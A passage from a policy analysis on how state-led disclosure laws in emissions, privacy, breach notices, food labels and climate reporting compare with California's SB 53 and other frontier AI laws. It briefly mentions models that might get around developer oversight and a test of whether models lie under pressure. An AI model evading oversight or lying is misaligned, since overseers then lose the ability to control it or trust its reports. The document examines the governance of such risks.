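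A second lawsuit concerns the four waivers, the oldest from 2009, that the EPA relabelled in June 2026. Repealing them would have barred California indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). Judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary injunction on 2 September, writing that the EPA could not tell Congress one thing while ignoring the consequences of the new label. The government appealed on 15 September (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). Senior Republican senators asked the appeals court on 4 November to overturn the injunction, although the Senate had by then effectively run out of time to vote on the waivers, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson,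 2026).

Companies do not always welcome repeal. After the 2019 withdrawal, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made separate agreements with California to keep cutting emissions. They had already paid to redesign their fleets, and demand for electric cars was growing. But Toyota and General Motors were among the firms that lobbied for relief before the 2025 resolutions. Voluntary compliance kept part of the programme going through one federal reversal. This is somewhat reassuring for AI disclosure, because the leading developers were publishing frameworks before any law required it, but voluntary compliance is a poor substitute for a duty when companies' interests change.

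### How well does the analogy fit AI disclosure?

How far a state's disclosure rule applies in practice beyond its borders depends on more than the size of its market. California can test a car sold there because the car is physically in the state, but a frontier AI framework describes a company's conduct, much of which may happen elsewhere. A state's power over a model its residents use is similar to its power over cars, but it has less power over a model that a developer runs only for its own staff in another state. California does have one advantage it lacked with cars, because several leading AI developers have their headquarters there, while the big American car makers were based around Detroit.

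There is also less need to limit the number of different rules for AI disclosure than for car emissions, because a developer can write different versions of a document more easily than a car maker can build different versions of an engine. The car precedent fits AI audits better, because conflicting audit rules would cost developers more than conflicting disclosure rules.

No act of Congress authorizes the state AI laws. For now this makes them safer than California's car standards in one respect, because no federal agency can withdraw permission for them. But it also means that states copying California's AI law don't have to match it, which is why incident deadlines differ and Illinois requires an audit. Under a rule like section 177, Illinois could not have required audits until California did. The car arrangement keeps costs down by letting only California set its own standards, but the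 most useful experiment in AI disclosure so far, the audit requirement, came from Illinois. The loss of such experiments deserves weight if Congress considers a waiver for AI.

Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress is best placed to preempt state laws once conflicting ones have started to multiply but before they become entrenched. With three state AI laws enacted, Congress is roughly where it was with cars in 1967, except that the AI laws conflict less than car makers feared state emissions laws would.

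California would also struggle to claim special local conditions for AI. Its case for separate car standards began with smog, and the state still has seven of the country's ten worst areas for ozone pollution. But the waiver refusal in 2008 and the withdrawal in 2019 both concerned greenhouse gases, where opponents could argue that California faced the same problem as the rest of the country. They could say the same of catastrophic AI risk, so an AI waiver would have to rest on the value of California's policy experiments.

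AI disclosure meets the expertise condition least. California started work on car pollution almost a decade before the federal government did, and its regulators later had the laboratories to challenge manufacturers' accounts. California's AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The body that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal Commerce Department. In 1967 Congress preserved a state programme whose staff knew more about car pollution than federal officials did, and no state has yet built a comparable programme for AI.

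## What happened when states led on privacy, food labels and climate reporting?

Car emissions standards regulate a product, but American states have also acted before the federal government on data breach notices, consumer privacy, food labels and corporate climate reports, all of which are disclosure duties or rely heavily on them. Of these, only the nutrition label on packaged food became a strong national rule.

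### Breach notices: fifty state laws and no general federal one

In 2002 a hacker got into payroll records for about 265,000 California state employees, including the state's legislators. Later that year California passed the first American law requiring organisations to tell people when an outsider had obtained their unencrypted personal data.

Other states paid little attention to California's breach notification law until 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint found that criminals posing as customers had obtained records on about 145,000 people. ChoicePoint first wrote to some 35,000 Californians, because only California required notice, and told people elsewhere after their attorneys general objected. Legislators in other states now had an obvious grievance, and many passed their own laws over the next two years. Alabama was the last state to pass one, in 2018.

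Congress has set breach rules for health records and a few other sectors but has never passed a general law. One likely reason is that companies could tolerate the state laws. A firm with customers in thirty states can write one notice that satisfies the strictest state's law and send it to everybody.

Florida gives companies 30 days to notify people of a data breach and Texas gives them 60, while many other states require only that they avoid unreasonable delay. The laws also differ in whether companies must also notify a regulator, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*. Breach laws don't close the gap in the state AI laws for stolen model weights, because they protect personal data, which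 weights normally are not.

It is harder to tell whether the notices do any good. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used the differences in when states adopted their laws to estimate the effect on identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 2002 and 2009. They allowed for each state's usual level of theft and for the national trend. Suppose reports rise by 25 percent in states without a law and by 20 percent in a state that has just adopted one. The method would credit the law with a 4 percent reduction (1.20 ÷ 1.25 = 0.96).

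Identity theft caused by data breaches fell by an estimated 6.1 percent. Breaches caused at most 35 percent of known identity thefts, so identity theft overall would have fallen by only about 2 percent.

This result is not very robust. A 2008 draft by Romanosky and colleagues, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported a 2 percent reduction from another early version. The FTC data also omit the many victims who never contact the agency. A breach notice may prompt some people to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored, which would hide part of the benefit. Companies that send notices nationwide, as ChoicePoint eventually did, also help people in states without a law, which shrinks the difference that the method measures.

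Breach laws are supposed to work mainly by threatening a company's reputation and sales. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still described the question of whether they work as "far from settled". AI incident reports go to officials instead of customers, so their effect depends much less on public embarrassment and much more on how officials respond.

### Privacy: many followers, few copies

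California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents the right to see the data that companies hold on them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a ballot initiative. In 2020 voters approved a stricter version, which also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, the first American agency devoted to privacy. Legislators can amend the 2020 measure only in ways that further its purpose, so they cannot easily weaken it.

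By November 2026, 23 states had comprehensive privacy laws, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies. LexisNexis' *Consumer Privacy Remains Focus for State Legislators* notes that the International Association of Privacy Professionals also counted 23 in June, excluding narrower laws such as Florida's.

Most of these states followed Virginia's 2021 law rather than California's. Virginia's law is more business-friendly, and Amazon partly wrote it, as The Record reported. In January 2025 the advocacy group EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded the 19 state laws then in existence. EPIC's *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025) gives eight of them an F and none an A. California had received the highest grade, a B+, in the previous year's edition. Both groups want stricter laws, so the grades partly reflect their own preferences.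 But lawyers who advise companies also describe Virginia's law as the common template. The four laws passed in 2026 generally follow it, according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026).

State privacy laws may now be diverging. ArentFox Schiff's *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide* (2026) describes Republican legislatures adding exemptions to the Virginia model and Democratic ones extending it to more kinds of data. But there are limits to how far a single state will go. Vermont's governor vetoed a 2024 bill partly because it let individuals sue companies, which he said would make the state "a national outlier".

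States may copy a more lenient law instead of the strict first one if industry offers it to legislators. New York and Illinois did not weaken California's AI law when they wrote their own versions, but weaker laws could still follow. Only three states have acted so far, and Virginia's privacy law came three years after California's.

### Why Congress has not passed a privacy law

Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have barred companies from collecting more data than they needed, and it would have overridden most state privacy laws. California's privacy agency voted to oppose it, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that it did not guarantee the protections her state already had. The full House never voted on the bill.

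A second bipartisan bill, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, stalled in committee over similar objections. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), the privacy lawyer David Saunders attributes some of the failures to legislators from California and other states who opposed preemption. *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours a single national rule, makes the opposite complaint that exceptions in such bills undermine the purpose of preemption. A clause that protects enough state laws to win California's support may therefore lose the support of the businesses that wanted the bill.

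House Republicans introduced a third bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, and both the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said at a June hearing that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and invalidate state breach notification laws (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). By September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP thought the chance of a comprehensive privacy law passing that year was "vanishingly small".

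The 2026 bill is weaker than the one California helped to stop in 2022. ITIF, which approves of the change, writes that the new bill follows the "consensus" of the state laws more closely and drops expensive provisions from the two earlier bills. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told the hearing that the new bill's limits on data collection were a step back from those bills, because companies could collect what they liked if they disclosed it. California kept its own law, but 27 states still have no comprehensive privacy law, and the states that followed Virginia have given Congress a weaker model to copy. This is a drawback of defending a strong state law, although nobody can know whether the 2022 bill would have passed the Senate.

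### How much does a patchwork cost?

Businesses that want a federal privacy law usually point to the cost of complying with many state laws. CCIA makes that argument without giving a figure. The best-known figure comes from ITIF, which estimated in 2022 that state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over a decade. ITIF's funders include large technology companies.

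The estimate assumes that all fifty states legislate, but fewer than half have. It also adds up what state laws cost out-of-state firms without separating out the cost of differences between the laws, and a federal law would impose some of the same costs. Measuring the cost of a patchwork would require comparing fifty different laws with a single federal law of similar strictness.

In 2019, consultants working for California's attorney general estimated that complying with the state's privacy act would initially cost businesses up to $55 billion. They assumed that as many as three-quarters of California's businesses would have to comply, at a cost ranging from $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for one with more than 500. The estimate covers only one law, so it cannot show how much additional laws would add.

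The extra cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on how companies respond. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Privacy Framework Would Shift Power Back to Companies* (2026) reports that a federal law could save companies billions. In the same article, Val Ilchenko of the compliance firm TrustArc says some companies simply follow California's rules everywhere. Those companies pay to comply with the strictest law once and then spend relatively little on the rest. In the invented prices used earlier, a first filing costs 100 and each further one costs 5 if the rules match or 40 if they conflict. Filing under 23 laws would then cost 210 or 980, so that one assumption can change the estimate almost fivefold. In *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove finds more similarities than differences among the state laws, which suggests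 a figure towards the lower end.

AI disclosure laws affect far fewer companies, and the heavier duties apply only to large ones. If a developer spent $2 million on each of the three state AI laws, the amount the California study assumed for its biggest firms, the total of $6 million would be 1.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The cost of paperwork alone is therefore a weak reason to displace these laws.

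### Two food labels, two bargains

Food companies have asked Congress to replace state labelling rules twice, with opposite results for consumers.

In the late 1980s many states were considering bills on nutrition labels, and manufacturers feared having to meet a different set of requirements in each state. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that manufacturers lobbied for federal preemption, while state leaders worried that Congress would replace their rules with weak ones enforced from far away. George H. W. Bush's administration was also sceptical of preemption, but came to support it once legislators in Congress had written tough rules and given the states power to enforce them.

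The result was the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which put the standard "Nutrition Facts" panel on most packaged food. States may not require a different panel, but they can sue a company in federal court for breaking the federal rule after giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 30 days' notice. The rule can therefore still be enforced if the FDA does not act. Congress also left states free to require safety warnings, which protected an existing California law on toxic chemicals.

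In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food from July 2016. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would take effect only if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Vermont has only about 650,000 people, but several large manufacturers, including General Mills and Campbell's, announced that they would label products nationwide because separate packaging for Vermont was impractical.

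Less than a month after Vermont's food labelling law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that overrode it. The federal law let manufacturers choose between a printed statement, a symbol and a digital code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. It gave the Department of Agriculture no power to fine companies or recall products for breaking the labelling rule, and companies did not have to comply until 2022. Vermont's law still led to the first federal label, but that label was much less visible to shoppers than the one Vermont had required.

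Fu and Phillips-Robins partly blame the substance of Vermont's rule. A broad expert consensus held that genetically modified food posed no additional risk, and many people thought a prominent label would confuse shoppers, so supporters had trouble defending the label in Congress. The link between nutrition and health was much less controversial in 1990.

### Climate reports: one state and a retreating federal agency

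In 2023 California passed two laws requiring large companies that do business in the state to report on climate change. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions in three categories. For a commercial bakery, Scope 1 covers emissions from the gas burned in its ovens, Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 includes emissions from the farm that grows its wheat. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. In 2025 the state's preliminary list of companies likely to fall under the laws had more than 4,000 names, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Court Pauses Implementation of California Climate Reporting Law*.

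A weaker national rule followed in March 2024, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required public companies to report climate risks and some large ones to also report Scope 1 and 2 emissions that investors would consider important. Companies and Republican-led states sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within weeks. A year later, under a new president, it stopped defending the rule in court. The SEC had issued the rule without a new statute from Congress, so a change of leadership was enough to end the effort.

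California's laws have survived politically but not entirely in court. Business groups sued in 2024, arguing that the laws violated free speech, conflicted with the Clean Air Act and burdened commerce between states. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Welcomes Decision to Pause California Climate Disclosure Law* (2025) objects that one state should not be able to impose such a burden. A district court refused to block either law in August 2025. In November, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in place.

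The Ninth Circuit's main ruling, on 9 November 2026, addressed only free speech. A divided panel let California require Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports, which were due the next day. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges regarded the reports as factual information about a company's own operations that investors could use, and credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. Those studies are better evidence of an effect than any found for breach notices, though emissions are something companies can measure each year.

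The panel found that the Scope 3 requirement and the whole of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional. Scope 3 figures depend on suppliers and customers, so companies often have to use industry averages. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), SB 261 requires companies to predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational harm. The ruling settles only whether California can enforce the laws while the case continues. The district court must now decide whether Scope 3 can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it cannot, the court could block the Scope 1 and 2 requirements too. The losing side has until about 23 November to ask a larger panel of judges to rehear the case.

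An AI transparency report contains both facts about the company's own product, such as a model's release date, and predictions, such as those in a summary of catastrophic risk. A challenger could therefore try to extend the reasoning about SB 261 to AI.

### Why only one of these efforts produced a strong national rule

| Subject | What states did | National result |
|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | California in 2002; all fifty states by 2018 | No general federal law |
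| Consumer privacy | California in 2018; 23 states by 2026, most on a weaker model | Bills of 2022 and 2024 failed; the 2026 bill is very unlikely to pass this year |
| Nutrition labels | Many states considered different rules | Strong federal label in 1990, which states can enforce |
| Genetically modified food | Vermont's law took effect; two others were waiting | Weaker federal label in 2016 |
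| Climate reports | California in 2023 | The SEC abandoned its rule; a court blocked part of California's |

The number of states that legislate does not explain these results. Breach laws in fifty states did not lead to a general federal law, but a large number of state bills on nutrition labels was enough to produce a strong one.

How badly companies needed Congress to act mattered more. A food manufacturer cannot easily print a different package for each state, but a company can send one breach notice to everyone or follow California's privacy rules nationwide. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that federal regulation is most likely when industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. Because of that fear, supporters of nutrition labels could offer companies uniformity and get strict rules in return. Companies were equally anxious about labels for genetically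 modified food in 2016, but supporters had weaker evidence and a state law was already in force, so companies wanted a quick replacement more than a careful one.

Letting states enforce federal nutrition label rules helped win their support in 1990, but enforcement power alone is not enough. The SECURE Data Act would give state attorneys general that power, and Democrats still oppose it because its rules are weaker than some states' current privacy laws. California also had more to lose in 2022 than any state did over nutrition labels, because it had a privacy agency and a voter-approved privacy law.

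Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that AI frameworks and transparency reports are closer to breach notices than to food packages, because one document can satisfy several similar laws. If that continues, companies will have little reason to accept a strict federal rule in exchange for uniformity, and the state laws could last for years without one. Audits are more likely to lead developers to ask Congress for a federal law, especially if other states adopt requirements that conflict with the one in Illinois. Supporters of audits could then offer uniformity in exchange for a strict federal rule, as supporters of nutrition labels did. They have until January 2028, when the Illinois requirement takes effect, to negotiate before companies face a deadline like Vermont's.

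## How far does one jurisdiction's AI disclosure law reach?

A disclosure law can have effects outside its own jurisdiction if companies find it easiest to follow the rule everywhere or if other legislatures copy it. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung call the first a de facto effect and the second a de jure effect in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). California's SB 53 has had both. People anywhere can read the documents that companies publish to comply with it, and New York, Illinois and two members of Congress have reused much of its text. There is much less evidence that companies disclose more because of it.

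### Why a public document travels and a confidential report does not

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as both its frontier AI framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the EU's Code of Practice. Anyone can read it, and OpenAI would gain nothing by limiting it to readers in California and Europe.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on companies and laws abroad. In Bradford's account, companies follow a strict rule worldwide when the market that imposes it is too valuable to leave and when making separate versions of a product would cost more than making one strict version. A web page meets the second condition almost completely, whereas cars met it only partly.

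Under the confidential duties, by contrast, an office with no legal claim to a report has no reason to expect one. Officials in Brussels, for example, should have a fuller version of OpenAI's framework than the summary Californians can read. When an incident is reportable, OpenAI says it will send information to the "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines", which means a separate filing under each law that applies. A state can therefore get most of the benefit of California's publication law without passing its own, but without an incident-reporting law it gets little more than California's anonymised yearly summary.

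An Illinois audit will only partly inform people in other states, because they will be able to read the published results but not the private material the auditor sees.

People outside a jurisdiction can read what companies publish under its disclosure law, but the law doesn't give them the power to enforce those commitments. Texas, for example, could not seek a penalty under SB 53 if OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, though California could.

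### How much did other legislatures copy?

Legislators who consult the same experts may arrive at the same ideas, so similar laws do not prove copying. Matching arbitrary numbers are better evidence of it. Nothing about AI makes 50 casualties a more natural definition of catastrophe than 100, so a state that switches from one to the other has probably consulted its neighbour's law.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled the text of SB 53, and later amended the act. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta record the changes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, their comparison of state and international rules for CSIS, a Washington think tank.

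| | New York's earlier version | California's SB 53 | New York's law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test for the heavier duties | Model cost at least $100 million in computing | Company revenue over $500 million | Company revenue over $500 million |
| Small models distilled from larger ones | Covered if computing cost at least $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | At least 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
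| Loss of control as a listed risk | No | Yes | Yes |

Illinois and a pending Massachusetts bill also use the figure of 50. CSIS suggests there was a "lock-in effect", where California arrived at a version that was less controversial with industry and other states then moved towards it. But the shared compute threshold is poor evidence of California's influence because it dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

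The three state laws share wording as well as numbers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI describes their transparency provisions as "substantially identical" (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill called the Great American AI Act. Bullock finds that parts of its transparency section come "almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development, and this could displace SB 53 itself.

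Legislators copied the publication duty most faithfully. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California did, and a pending Michigan bill would let developers decide whether and how to report them at all. Requirements for outside verification vary most. California legislators added one to their bill in July 2025 and removed it before passage, Illinois kept one, and the federal draft borrows a system of licensed private verifiers from Virginia and Connecticut. The draft also lets the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of frameworks and model cards, a power that SB 53 does not give to anyone.

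Copying spreads mistakes too, such as California's gap for stolen weights that have not yet hurt anyone.

### Did the rules come from Brussels?

Siegmann and Anderljung assessed an early proposal for the AI Act, using the EU's rules on data privacy, product liability and product safety as case studies. ChatGPT appeared a few months later, and European legislators had to rework the Act to cover models like it. The Act's frontier rules are therefore a new test of the Brussels effect.

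CSIS doubts that the EU exported these disclosure rules and describes what happened as "coevolution". Biden's executive order came before the EU's AI Act, and the Europeans negotiating the Act used the order's compute threshold as a benchmark. Some of the same people then worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and soon afterwards began chairing a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor had commissioned. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views to policymakers in both the EU and the US.

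The contents of the state laws support this account. State legislators copying the AI Act would probably have adopted its lower compute threshold or its coverage of manipulation and fundamental rights, and they adopted neither. CSIS does have a reason to prefer this account, since it wants the federal government to build on the state laws and warns against treating them as European imports.

Companies also supplied some of the ideas. When Anthropic agreed to sign the Code, it wrote that the frameworks the Code requires "build upon" the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. A law's influence is therefore hard to measure, because a company's conduct may match a rule that was based on what the company already did.

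### What five developers published before and after

A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, shows that all five leading American developers had a safety framework before SB 53 took effect. The law therefore doesn't explain why these frameworks exist, though it may have changed their contents.

| Developer | Framework in autumn 2025 | Published since | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
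| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Signed |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025; Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 to 3.4, 2026 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Signed |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Refused |
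| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, December 2025; revised June 2026 | Signed only the safety and security chapter |

Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, was the first major developer to publish its compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a voluntary policy and a separate document written for regulators. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frontier AI framework. By giving that title to its newer document, OpenAI has probably limited which of its promises California can enforce.

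The best evidence of a Brussels effect on companies is their coverage of harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The EU Code lists this risk, but no American state does. OpenAI's joint document covers it, Anthropic added it to the risk levels in its compliance framework in March 2026, and xAI began covering it in June. Californians can therefore read about a risk their own law leaves out. They do not learn much, because OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has not defined any levels of danger for it. OpenAI also limits some promises by jurisdiction, such as its promise to update a model's report when the case for the model's safety weakens, which applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act.

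xAI's two frameworks show both laws at work. The first, xAI (2025), cites SB 53 and quotes its definition of catastrophic risk in full. Bullock calls it "barebones", and much of it does describe what xAI "may" do. It still contained two limits that an outsider could test. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit is remarkably loose, but it is a limit.

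The revised version, xAI (2026), follows the EU Code's vocabulary and describes a fuller process for assessing risk. It replaces both numbers with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that have no figures, so outsiders have less to check. Two consecutive sentences on the risk that remains after safeguards match OpenAI's text of a month earlier word for word. They mention "risk tiers", which OpenAI's document sets out but xAI's account of its four main risks does not. xAI's framework now looks more like its competitors', and the companies may have worked from a common template.

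A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken a commitment. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and wrote in its list of changes that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". This is one of the few changes that a company has itself attributed to the law.

That example comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the most systematic comparison of these documents so far. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. For each material change, Zhu recorded whether the commitment became weaker or stronger, and whether a reader could have learned of the change from the company's own account of the revision.

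| | Revisions before 1 January 2026 | Revisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |
| Material changes that the company's account did not clearly identify | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons for a material change, but these figures don't suggest that the duty has made changes easier to spot. A company can explain in general terms why it revised a framework without listing what it changed. The second row excludes xAI's revisions, because Zhu could find no published account of any of them, and four Anthropic revisions from 2026 that came with marked-up copies showing every edit. With so few revisions on each side, a difference of six or seven points could easily be due to chance. Language models did most of the coding, and no second person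 checked it independently.

The first row also makes the frameworks look worse than they may be, because it leaves out new commitments. Zhu's counts add up to 121 of these in the later revisions and 52 in the earlier ones. Meta accounts for 57 of the 121. It had refused to sign the EU Code, citing legal uncertainties (PPC Land, 2025), but it could not opt out of SB 53 in the same way. The timing of its revision is consistent with an effect of California's law, although Meta might have rewritten its framework anyway. The same revision changed the rule for models that reach Meta's "high" risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Among the five developers' 2026 revisions in Zhu's comparison, only Google's April revision and Meta's strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened. Meta's strengthened 13 and weakened 11.

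### What transparency scores can and cannot show

The best-known measure of openness in the industry predates SB 53. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators covering how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

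The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since then partly reflects new indicators and a different set of companies, so it doesn't measure only changes in conduct. But among companies scored in both years, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29.

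These scores cannot show the effect of SB 53, because Wan and colleagues finished scoring before October 2025 and the law took effect the following January. The EU's duties had applied for about two months when scoring ended. Companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. However, companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Stanford HAI concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

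Later editions of the index will cover a period when SB 53 is in force, but they will still be an imprecise test of the law. Many of the index's points are for information that SB 53 does not require, such as the sources of training data, so a developer could comply fully and still get a low score.

### Where the reach ends

Zhu's collection covers the twelve developers that published a framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies made voluntary safety commitments. They include firms from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. American and European law has not yet led DeepSeek or Alibaba to publish a comparable document.

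One possible reason is that the state laws do not cover their models. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number above 10^26 may well be higher, since Anthropic also publishes a framework under SB 53 and companies disclose very little about their training compute. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a developer is covered. The EU's lower threshold covers more models, and the AI Office can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. CSIS thinks this power could apply to DeepSeek's models.

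Open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, are difficult to reach for another reason. A covered developer that releases one must still publish a framework and a transparency report, which are as easy to read as any others. Incident reporting is much harder. xAI, for example, says in its framework that it may respond to an incident by closing user accounts or shutting down the system, and it relies partly on monitoring its own services to detect one. A developer can do none of this for a copy running on someone else's computer. This limitation matters more as open models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts them about four months behind the best closed models, although Mozilla has long campaigned for open software.

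The public gets little more than a general description of models that a company uses only in-house. OpenAI's framework covers these models only "in some cases", where a model might get around its developer's oversight. The quarterly summaries that California and New York require are confidential, and nobody outside the company has to check them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because written statements could later prove false. That deterrent depends on somebody eventually finding out, which is least likely for a system no outsider uses. The paper also suggests that developers publish redacted versions of the summaries, which would let other states benefit from them with little extra effort.

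Finally, a company can keep a product out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that handles images, blaming unpredictable regulation. If a developer did the same with a frontier model today, the AI Office could not require a Model Report on it, but Europeans could still read the transparency report that California requires. Dividing users this way is not always practical. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw public access for Americans too, according to Bullock.

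## Can developers pick the jurisdiction that asks least?

Moving its head office changes few of a developer's duties, because the frontier AI laws apply based on what a company trains or where it offers its models. Developers have more influence over which government writes the rules, and since 2025 some have spent a great deal of money trying to sway that choice.

People use "forum shopping" for four different practices, and a law that blocks one can leave the others open.

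| Practice | What makes it possible | How a statute can close it off |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the company | Duties depend on where a company is based | Tie duties to where people can use the model |
| Choosing the regulator | A company's home or charter decides who supervises it | Name one regulator, or let others act too |
| Choosing the court | Several courts could hear the same challenge | Name one court |
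| Lobbying for a level of government | Congress can displace state law | No statute can stop it, but a federal floor lowers the reward |

### What ties a developer to each law

California's SB 53 has the widest wording. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, and the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) does not limit that definition by location. DLA Piper (2025) contrasts this with New York's RAISE Act, which covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

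California's wider wording may be more vulnerable in court, because a developer could argue that the state is regulating conduct outside its borders. MultiState thinks New York's clause could help its law survive that kind of constitutional challenge.

But New York's clause leaves a gap, because it depends on where each model is built or used, not on where the company does business. If a developer offers one model to New Yorkers and keeps a more capable one for its staff in Texas, the second probably falls outside the RAISE Act unless people in New York help to build or run it. The confidential filing on internal use is meant to cover such models.

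Latham & Watkins reads the Illinois law as covering developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. But in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, that condition appears only in the registration section. The audit duty in that version lacks it, so the duty may cover more developers than the firm's summary suggests.

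The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, a copy of the Act's scope clause. A provider from outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the EU market, so it doesn't cover a model that is never placed on it.

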